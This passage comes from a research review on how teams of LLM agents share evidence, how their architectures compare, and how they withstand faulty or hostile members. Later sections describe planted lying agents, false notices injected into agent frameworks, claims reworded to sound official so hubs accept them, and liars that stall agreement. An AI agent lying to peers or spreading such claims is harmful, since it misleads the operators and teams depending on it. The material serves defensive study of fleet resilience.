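The researchers estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks by asking each agent in every round for an answer that no other agent would see. The further a team's rate of hiding dissent lay above its critical level, the less it gained from discussion. Agents hid dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

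But when Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their private answer, only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini, gained more from discussion. The other three, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private. Models that reasoned before answering often stated their dissent, but they readily adopted the majority's answer and shared mainly the clues that supported their own view. Switching their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. A designer using such models needs to get agents to share evidence against their own answers as well as their dissent.

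### Steering the discussion

The two rounds of facts and objections in the table do this with a fixed script. Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sums up the strongest evidence before it votes. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a controller that adapts to the discussion. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities, and the controller calculates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether the message added anything new. It then chooses whether to challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence or call on an agent that has spoken little.

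The best version, which uses simple hand-written rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench across twelve models. Agents that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the twelve, accuracy rose from 43% to 100%, compared with 95% for agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee that limits how far each proposed step falls short of the best available one on their own measure of progress. It does not guarantee that the final answer is right. To check a step, the controller must try every alternative, which multiplies the computation. The hand-written rules averaged 84% accuracy across fifteen models without this check. Even without it, the controller needs more model calls than a fixed speaking order, because it asks every agent for probabilities after each message.

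The same researchers found that agents can do better by discussing facts divided among them than by having all the facts without discussion. On a second set of problems, about group travel, agents with all the facts and no discussion averaged 37%. Agents with divided facts averaged 50% after an ordinary discussion and 67% with the best controller for that task. The facts were evidently hard to use when agents received them all at once. But the agents with divided facts also had several rounds to reason, so dividing the facts may not have caused the improvement.

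### Stronger models and real documents

HiddenBench consists of short invented statements, and most of the models originally tested on it are now old. Park and colleagues used contracts, company filings, medical records and code, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each problem they identified a minimal set of facts sufficient for the right decision. Dividing these facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with giving them all to one agent. When the team had to find the facts in the source documents, the rate fell by another 19.9 points.

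Only the first figure measures the performance lost to communication, since a single agent would also have trouble finding the facts in long documents. That figure may be somewhat too high, at least for GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts.

Longer messages recovered much of the loss. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain. If this holds elsewhere, a guard that reports in a short paragraph would do much better than one restricted to a single sentence, and might do nearly as well as one that writes a page.

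Irrelevant messages can do more harm than short ones. Park and colleagues gave 44 tax cases to teams in which some agents held none of the key facts. The pooled success rate for GPT-5.5 and two Qwen3 models was about 70% when these uninformed agents had nothing to read. It fell to 21% when the uninformed agents received the case documents, even though the agent making the final decision still had the same messages from the informed agents. Deleting the uninformed agents' messages before the final decision brought the rate back to 69%. The test does not establish whether the extra length or the misleading content caused the drop.

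How much reasoning the messages should contain depends on the reader. Park and colleagues took finished conversations and added correct inferences that combined the agents' facts, without stating the final answer. This raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model made the decision, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. An ideal reader would have gained nothing from these additions. The best way to organise the discussion also depended on the final reader. Teams did better with Qwen3 in that role when agents spoke in turn and could build on earlier messages, but with GPT-5.5 they did better when all the agents reported at once, without hearing one another.

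Agents can answer correctly even when they have not pooled what they know. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about patients and disasters, and scored the shared record that each discussion left behind. When all the information was reliable, dividing it among the agents lowered the record's score by about 34%, but the answers' accuracy by only 7% to 12%. An answer usually depends on only some of the facts, so it can be right even when the record omits others. Four guards could therefore correctly conclude that tonight's upload is a theft, but leave the foreign login out of the record for the next shift.

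## Experiments that compare whole architectures

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may score higher just because it had more attempts. To isolate the effect of how the agents are connected, an experimenter has to give every architecture the same model, tools and budget. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026. Their results differ partly because they controlled for different factors.

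### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, which combine five architectures and six benchmarks with eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds. In the decentralised teams, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer. A hybrid design adds some messages between workers to the centralised design. In the "independent" design, three agents work alone and an aggregator joins their outputs.

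The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks, with the change relative to one agent in brackets.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
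| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |

Centralised and mesh teams were never more than five percentage points apart, whereas switching from one agent to a team could raise or lower success by 28 points. For these tasks, choosing between a centre and a mesh therefore mattered much less than choosing whether to use a team. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, one agent succeeded on 34.4% of tasks and a centralised team on 27.8%. That benchmark and the one on software bugs used only 20 tasks each, so the result for any one model and architecture is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

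The planning tasks involve crafting objects in the game Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could see. No agent had private evidence to contribute, so coordinating added work without any benefit.

In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, one query after another, and did not search widely enough. The team assigned regulatory news, filings and business operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The four guards' investigation is more like this task because the guards can read their logs in parallel. But the financial teams may have done better because they found more evidence, rather than because they combined it better. Kim and colleagues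 gave every architecture the same tools but did not match the evidence that agents retrieved across architectures. Ao and colleagues consider this matching necessary for a fair comparison.

The budgets were not fully equal either. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent. The teams' overall success rate was almost the same as the single agent's, but they had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens in total. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in finance, while the losses in planning occurred despite it.

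### What the error factors measure

The most quoted numbers from this study are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in execution traces, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factors do not compare failure rates, which were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent. For example, independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, a ratio of 1.2.

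The independent design also has no cross-checking. Its aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so it cannot correct anything. The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore mainly between no checking and some checking. Decentralised teams, whose agents check one another, had a factor of 7.8. In a regression that included other measures of coordination, the factor had no detectable effect of its own on success.

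The specific mistakes are more informative about the value of a centre. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves slightly less often than decentralised ones (9.1% against 11.5%). Misunderstandings between agents occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams, 3.2% for decentralised teams and 12.4% for the hybrid, which had the most complicated communication. An orchestrator thus seems to help keep track of what the team knows, but this did not give centralised teams a higher success rate overall.

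### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the task, the language model and measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variance in success rate across configurations held out from the fitting. The language model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents alone explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing. The statistical model was better at ranking architectures, and identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

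It was less successful with three newer language models on the web-browsing tasks. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but the hybrid was best for none. GPT-5.2 scored 48% in both centralised and decentralised teams. Gemini 3.0 Pro did better in decentralised teams (50% against 44%), and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better in centralised ones (48% against 40%). A designer who changes the underlying model may therefore have to test the architecture again.

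The study also proposes a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. There are exceptions on both sides of this threshold. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. The regression term for the rule was also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

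In a smaller test on the web-browsing tasks, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with the same two models in the opposite roles. The differences are small, but they were in the same direction for models from all three companies. Both mixtures did worse than teams that used only the strong model. If strong workers also help more than a strong orchestrator in security work, the company should not put its best model at the centre and economise on the guards.

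### Assigning work and combining evidence

An orchestrator in these experiments both divides up the work and combines the results. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied only the division of work. They gave teams of one to five agents programming projects made up of twenty small functions. In one condition, a program assigned every function to an agent before work began. In the other, the agents chose their own tasks and coordinated by message. All agents in a team ran the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

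How much a team can speed up a project depends on how much of it the agents can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speedup from *s* workers to

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. Five agents can finish a project up to 3.6 times as fast if 90% of it can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. Mieczkowski and colleagues varied this share by making some functions depend on others.

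Across all the projects, teams with preassigned work had a median speedup of 1.36. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 0.88, so they were slower than a single agent. The self-organised agents overwrote one another's files, redid finished work and started on functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed software tests per run, against 4 for teams with preassigned work.

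Self-organised teams also sent many messages that weren't about the work. One agent with nothing to do repeatedly congratulated a colleague on finishing tasks, and another reported that it was blocked in thirteen consecutive rounds. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were not faster. The true difference may be larger than reported, because Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that still failed to finish after repeated attempts. Only self-organised teams ran out of time, which led to 91 retries.

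Preassigned teams instead lost time because no agent could take over from a slow one. The slowest agent in each round took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than average, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams, where faster agents could pick up unfinished tasks. The delay was longer when more of the functions depended on one another.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the preassigned teams centralised, but no agent led them or weighed their findings. The program that assigned the work also knew in advance which functions depended on which, whereas an orchestrator would have to work this out and might get it wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence for assigning tasks before work begins, but it did not test where a fleet should combine evidence.

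Each of the four guards can access different logs, which already determines who reads what, so the conflicts seen in the coding teams are more likely to arise when the guards respond to an attack. One guard might disconnect a server while another is still copying evidence from it. The company could prevent this by allowing only one agent to disconnect each server.

### Settings between the two poles

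*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests fifteen settings, from fully centralised to fully decentralised. At the centralised end, a controller plans the work, picks an agent for each step and reviews the result. At the decentralised end, whichever agent holds the question decides whether to answer it, split it or forward it. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator breaks the question into pieces and sends each piece to one of these two systems at random, with a probability that depends on the setting. All five agents run the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

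In five of six test conditions, the best average score came from a setting between the two ends of the dial. Most of these peaks involved little or no mixing of central control and local autonomy, so they give little support for combining the two. The dial runs through the probabilities twice, first with small pieces and then with larger ones. A setting of 0.5 therefore sends every small piece to the decentralised system, rather than splitting them evenly, while a setting of 0.5001 sends almost every larger piece to the centralised one.

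The table shows the settings in which one system handled everything, or practically everything. "C" stands for centralised and "D" for decentralised.

| Problems | Whole question, C | Whole question, D | Small pieces, C | Small pieces, D | Larger pieces, C | Larger pieces, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 88.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
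| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 58.6% |
| Graduate-level questions (R-Bench-T) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 68.3% |
| Two-investor problems (SMFR) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 36.5% | 29.5% |

This table shows four of the five intermediate peaks, although a half-and-half mixture of small pieces tied for one of them. The fifth, which is not shown, is in competition mathematics, where sending 20% of the larger pieces to the decentralised system scored 66.7%. That is 0.8 points above the almost fully centralised setting, a smaller difference than the spread between repeated runs.

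Breaking up the question often made a bigger difference than the choice of system. The centralised system's score on the puzzles rose from 21.7% to 75.0% when it received them in small pieces. Peng and colleagues say their results do not show that mixing caused the gains. They think breaking up the question may have contributed, but they cannot isolate its effect because the execution and the way answers were combined also changed.

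Neither system won consistently. With small pieces, the decentralised system did better on three of the six sets of problems, the centralised one did better on two, and they tied on the other. In most conditions the agents had practised on other BBH puzzles, which may partly explain the decentralised system's 95.3% on that benchmark. But practice did not always help. After practice on MMLU-Pro, the decentralised system's two runs on whole questions scored about 46% and 82%.

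The study used the same model throughout but did not equalise the budgets. The centralised system could plan for up to twelve rounds, while the decentralised one could make at most five attempts and three transfers per task. Breaking up a question also adds model calls, which could account for some of the improvement. None of the problems gave an agent evidence that the others lacked, so the study compares ways of organising reasoning, not ways of fusing observations.

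### One agent with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of tokens that a single agent or a whole team could use for intermediate reasoning. Each question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, requires several facts in sequence. They tested four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families, both as a single agent and in five kinds of team. The table shows the average accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question among workers who act one after another. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

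| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens was too small for one agent or a team to reason usefully. At every higher limit, a single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Its advantage over debate and the ensemble nearly disappeared once the budget was large enough for several agents to share. Debate sometimes scored highest, for example when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the harder of the two question sets. The results justify trying one agent first, but they do not show that one agent is always better.

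Each limit set the most tokens a system could use, and a system could use fewer. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 250 tokens of visible reasoning when it worked as a single agent and about twice that when it worked as a sequential team. The single agent still did better. Of the questions that only one of the two systems got right, the single agent got 124 and the team got 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and often drifted from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

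Tran and Kiela predicted these results from the data processing inequality, which assumes a reader that makes full use of its context. They tested the prediction's limits by corrupting the text given to Qwen3. One agent did better than the sequential team when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the team did better at 70%. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The team's advantage under severe damage resembles Anchan and Sen's result with long ledgers, where a crowded context made a single agent unreliable and fresh agents helped.

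*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.3 points higher than a single-agent method that used a comparable amount of computation. A mixture of agents, in which later agents read earlier agents' answers and write improved ones, scored 2.7 points higher.

The two studies compared teams with different baselines. Tran and Kiela used one long line of reasoning, while *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* used self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and a vote decides. A team might well beat a vote among separate attempts but lose to a single agent that spends the same budget on one careful attempt. The tasks also differed. A team can get a multi-hop question wrong if a summary drops one link in the chain, whereas every agent can attempt a complete exam question and then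 compare answers with the others.

The budgets also differed, since Tran and Kiela counted only reasoning tokens, while the other study compared overall computation. But a stricter count does not necessarily favour teams. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) compared debate and a mixture of agents with self-consistency on the same exam benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model. With total tokens held equal, debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The mixture scored 7.2 points lower, with an interval entirely below zero. The small gains in the other study may therefore depend on which models the teams use.

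Other comparisons also suggest that the result depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, found that splitting the work into subgoals did better than working on the whole problem with Gemini 3, but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team did no better than one agent with an equal number of model calls. It only tied, at 73.9%, when it had two to three times as much computation.

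### Debate against a simple vote

A team can also be compared with a vote among its own members. Choi and colleagues did this in 2025 for 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the average accuracy as 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% after five agents debated and 74.7% for a vote among the answers those agents had given before debating. The debate therefore took more computation than the vote and lowered accuracy by about three points. A comparison with only a single answer would have made discussion appear to help, although the improvement came from collecting five answers.

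This mistake affects much of the published evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that baseline. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of agent teams, so the figures do not show how often teams help in general.

Discussion can lower accuracy when agents abandon right answers too readily. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *r*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *w*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, the expected change in that share is

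(1 − *p*)*r* − *pw*,

which is negative when *p* is above *r*/(*r* + *w*). With *r* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, the limit is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%. The formula treats both probabilities as constant, although agents are in fact more likely to change their minds when many others disagree with them.

Discussion also makes the agents' errors more alike, so a final vote can correct fewer of them. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on exam questions, five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after a debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

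### Equal budgets with divided evidence

In the debates described so far, every agent had the same question and no private evidence, so messages could not add information about the answer, and debate was just another way to use computation. Each of the four guards, by contrast, has evidence that the others lack.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case with 200 hidden-profile problems. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw all the misleading shared facts and two of the six facts divided among them. When the copies debated, they reached the right answer on 18.2% of problems. A vote over 30 separate answers used nearly as many tokens but was right on only 1.0%, because the shared facts misled most of the voters. A single agent with all the facts was right on 92.5% and used about 3% as many tokens as the debate.

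But the debate did not beat the vote by pooling evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other problems, accuracy rose to 24.8%, about the same as random guessing among the four options. When all five agents favoured the wrong option, an agent switched away from it 4% of the time after reading the others' real messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. The real messages mostly reinforced the shared mistake. On 94% of the problems, at least one agent left out some of its private facts.

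Stronger reasoners do not necessarily share their evidence more reliably, though newer or larger models might. In an exploratory test on 50 problems, DeepSeek-R1 14B, which is trained to reason before it answers, solved every problem when it had all the facts. When the facts were divided among five copies that debated each other, they solved none of the problems, and 94% of the text the model generated was private thinking.

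## Experiments that plant a faulty, hostile or cheating agent

The agents in those comparisons all kept running and tried to answer correctly. A deployed fleet also has to cope with agents that crash, pass on mistakes or work for an attacker, and the damage they do depends partly on their position in the fleet.

The simplest fault is an agent that stops. If every message in a star goes through a hub that works 99% of the time, the fleet is down 1% of the time, however reliable the other agents are. If five such nodes share the hub's job instead, and any three can do it, the fleet fails only when at least three are down at once. There are ten ways to choose three nodes from five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 100,000.

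This holds only if the nodes fail independently. If a tenth of each node's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at the company that hosts their model, all five fail together about one time in 1,000. That is 100 times as often, and adding more nodes would not help.

When nodes give wrong answers instead of stopping, something has to compare the answers, and it can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the failure rate of a group that votes as

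*v* + (1 − *v*)*f*,

where *v* is the probability that the vote counter fails and *f* is the probability that too many voters are wrong. If the counter fails 1% of the time, the group fails at least 1% of the time, however many voters it has. The counter is a single point of failure unless every agent counts the votes for itself.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a majority vote among three models that read official web pages and listed the hazard warnings for a chemical. Seven of the chemicals had more than one warning, and each of these was submitted ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. Voting protected the system from its weakest model but did not beat the best one, though seven chemicals are too few to show a real difference between one failure and none. The researchers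 calculate that if the component that counts the votes failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

### How many liars a network can tolerate

A Byzantine agent is one that may send any message, including different lies to different peers. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 how many Byzantine agents a group can tolerate. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates their result that a method can guarantee agreement among *N* fully connected agents, *B* of them Byzantine, only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. The limit applies when agents know who sent them a message but cannot prove to others what it contained.

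Three agents are too few to cope with one liar among them. Suppose the login agent tells the mail agent and the laptop agent whether to disconnect the finance server. Honest recipients must act alike, and they must obey the login agent if it is honest. The login agent tells the mail agent to disconnect, but the laptop agent says it was told to wait. The mail agent cannot tell whether the login agent sent conflicting orders or the laptop agent is lying, so it must disconnect in case the login agent is honest. If the login agent did send conflicting orders, the laptop agent must wait by the same reasoning, and the two honest agents do opposite things.

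With a fourth guard, three agents receive the order and can compare what they received and follow the majority. If the login agent is honest, at most one of the three misreports its order, so the majority is correct. If the login agent is the liar, the other three are honest, see the same three orders and reach the same conclusion. The three-guard problem also arises in larger fleets when *N* is 3*B* or less, because the fleet then divides into three groups of at most *B* agents, and a group of liars can put the other two groups in the position of the mail and laptop agents.

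Signed messages remove the ambiguity. The laptop agent could not forge an order from the login agent, and two conflicting orders signed by the login agent would prove that it had lied. A fleet that signs its messages can therefore tolerate more lying agents.

Without signatures, guaranteed agreement in a network with missing links also requires that the smallest number of agents whose loss would split the network be more than twice the number of Byzantine agents. A star splits if it loses its hub, and a chain splits if it loses any middle agent, so neither can guarantee agreement if any one agent could be Byzantine. Four guards in a full mesh can tolerate at most one Byzantine guard. Even then, the honest agents are only guaranteed to act alike, and they may all be wrong about the attack.

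A fusion centre that collects votes has a different limit. Suppose every sensor reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, but some lie by reporting the opposite. If 20% of the sensors lie, a randomly chosen vote is right 62% of the time. If 40% lie, it is right 54% of the time. If half lie, it is right 50% of the time, so the votes carry no information and the centre must rely on its prior probabilities. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove that half is the smallest share of lying sensors that can make the votes useless, whatever the sensors' accuracy. They assume that the centre is honest, that it cannot tell which sensors lie, and that each lying sensor knows only its own observation.

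An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors does best by flipping only some of their votes, so that the combined votes again carry no information. If the attacker flipped them all, a centre that expected most votes to be false could reverse them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes fusion rules that treat the choice of strategy as a game between attacker and centre. These rules can sometimes reach the right decision even when the attacker controls most of the sensors.

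The centre is easier to blind when agents report through a tree than when they report to it directly. Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks*, studied trees whose relays forward every vote from below, and found that an attacker can blind the centre by corrupting half of the nodes directly under it. In a fleet of 10,000 agents under 100 supervisors, that means 50 supervisors, or 0.5% of the fleet. If all 10,000 agents reported directly to the centre, the attacker would need to corrupt 5,000.

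These limits apply to sensors that all observe the same thing. Only the traffic agent reads the traffic logs, so if it falsely reports that nothing left the network, the other three guards can't outvote it because they didn't observe the upload. One lying agent out of four could then hide the theft, even though the fleet would be considered safe under both theorems.

### How one false claim spreads

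A mistake can also spread without anybody lying, because agents reuse what they read. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, an agent that reads a false claim from a colleague adopts it with probability *β*. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks the facts. At first, while few agents hold the claim, it gains ground if

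*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *A* is the table of who reads whom, and *ρ*(*A*), its spectral radius, is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. In a full mesh, *ρ*(*A*) is the number of colleagues each agent reads, so it is 3 for four guards. In a star, where an orchestrator exchanges messages with four guards, it is 2. If *β* is 0.2, the claim spreads in the mesh unless agents have at least a 60% chance of dropping it in each round. In the star, a 40% chance is enough to stop it.

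Xie and colleagues fitted this model to groups of five agents over five rounds. They gave one agent a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it. In six popular agent frameworks, they also planted a plausible but false notice that a data source had moved.

| Shape | Agents repeating the codeword after five rounds | Fitted *β* | Agents adopting the false notice in each framework |
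|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 100% | 0.67 | 100% (LangGraph), 100% (CrewAI) |
| Mesh | 98% | 0.37 | 100% (AutoGen), 100% (CAMEL) |
| Chain | 92% | 0.92 | 89% (LangChain), 100% (MetaGPT) |

The codeword spread fastest in the star and more slowly in the mesh. With the false notice, coverage rose one agent at a time in the chains, jumped in the stars once the hub had adopted the claim, and was complete within three messages in the meshes. But the mesh frameworks had only three agents and the others had four, so the codeword test is the fairer comparison of speed, although copying a meaningless string is not the same as believing a claim. The shape affected how fast the claim spread much more than how far it spread. Several frameworks included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the claim.

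The chain's result also shows a limit of the formula. A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition can never hold, yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. Each agent needed to receive it only once, and hardly any dropped it. The condition describes whether a claim keeps multiplying as agents reread one another, but a claim can take over a small fleet without multiplying. The fitted value of *β* also varies so much between shapes that it cannot be purely a measure of how credulous the agents are. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic that gives no guarantee for deployed systems.

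### Faulty hubs and faulty edges

Xie and colleagues also compared entry points for a false claim in the two star frameworks. A claim planted in the hub reached every agent in both, while one planted in a worker at the edge reached an average of 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering with an agent that argued for a wrong answer and never gave in. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, using six models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On questions that the group got right without an attacker, honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one 65% of the time when the hostile agent was the hub of a star, 33% in a full mesh and 24% when it was at the edge of a star.

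They explain the ordering with a model from sociology in which each agent's final belief is a weighted average of its own initial view and its neighbours' beliefs. Let *ψ* be the weight on the neighbours. A hostile hub is the only neighbour the others have, so it gets that whole weight from each of them. Its share of the average final belief in a group of *N*, counting its own, is

(1 + (*N* − 1)*ψ*) / *N*.

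With six agents and *ψ* = 0.5, a hostile hub's share is 58%. If agents give all their neighbours equal attention, the corresponding formulas give a hostile agent a share of 31% in a mesh and 23% at the edge of a star. Adding honest agents shrinks the mesh and edge shares towards zero, but it cannot make a hostile hub harmless, because the hub's share never falls below *ψ*.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They put one faulty agent into each of six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and tested the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, which have a supervising agent, by 10.5 in flat systems and by 23.7 in chains. *ResMAS* (2026) also found a hierarchy more resilient than a centralised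 layout with the same numbers of agents and links.

But Huang and colleagues never made the supervising agent faulty. In their two hierarchical systems, the fault was in a debater or a solver, while an honest judge or critic gave the final answer. They attribute the resilience to this top agent, which sees several agents' answers to the same subtask and can notice when one is wrong. Their result therefore applies to faults in the outer agents, and Abedini and colleagues also found a star safer than a mesh in that case. A hub that compares answers protects the fleet from faulty members, but no other agent checks the hub's own answers.

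An honest hub gives more protection if it checks what it receives instead of only relaying it. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into one message, LangGraph's final output contained it in at most 12% of runs. When they reworded the claim to sound official or urgent, the figure rose to between 98% and 100%. In CrewAI, which is also a star network, it rose from at most 3% to between 32% and 52%. The rewording added no evidence, so a hub that checked the claim against the facts would have rejected both versions. LangGraph's supervisor seems to have accepted or rejected the claim mainly because of its wording.

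The four guards' orchestrator would find checking harder than the judges in Huang and colleagues' systems did, because those judges had several answers to the same question and the orchestrator gets only one account of the traffic logs. To catch a hostile traffic agent, the orchestrator would have to fetch the logs itself from the server or have a second agent read them. Access to raw observations therefore has a security benefit that the theorems on reporting loss leave out, because they assume honest reports.

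Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need a second reader. The operator occasionally asks the agents questions to which it knows the answers, and reduces the influence of those that answer wrongly. They report that this limits attacks without preventing cooperation. The defence requires a central party to set each agent's influence, and it would miss an agent that lies only about the upload that matters.

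### Reaching agreement with a liar present

The Byzantine theorem guarantees that a suitable method exists, but not that language models will find it by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents an easy version of the problem. Each agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any one of those numbers.

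Even with no liar, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen, at 46.6% against 33.3%. Merely warning the agents that a liar might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents, and even one made agreement collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. These liars were also weaker than the theorem allows, since they had to send everyone the same message. In the guards' case, an attacker might only need to keep them arguing until the upload finishes, without persuading any of them that it is innocent.

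Anand and Pappas showed that a simple program can repair much of this. They ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents, using Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Before each agent saw the others' numbers, the program removed the six highest and the six lowest.

| Liars added to fifteen honest agents | Agreement without the program | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
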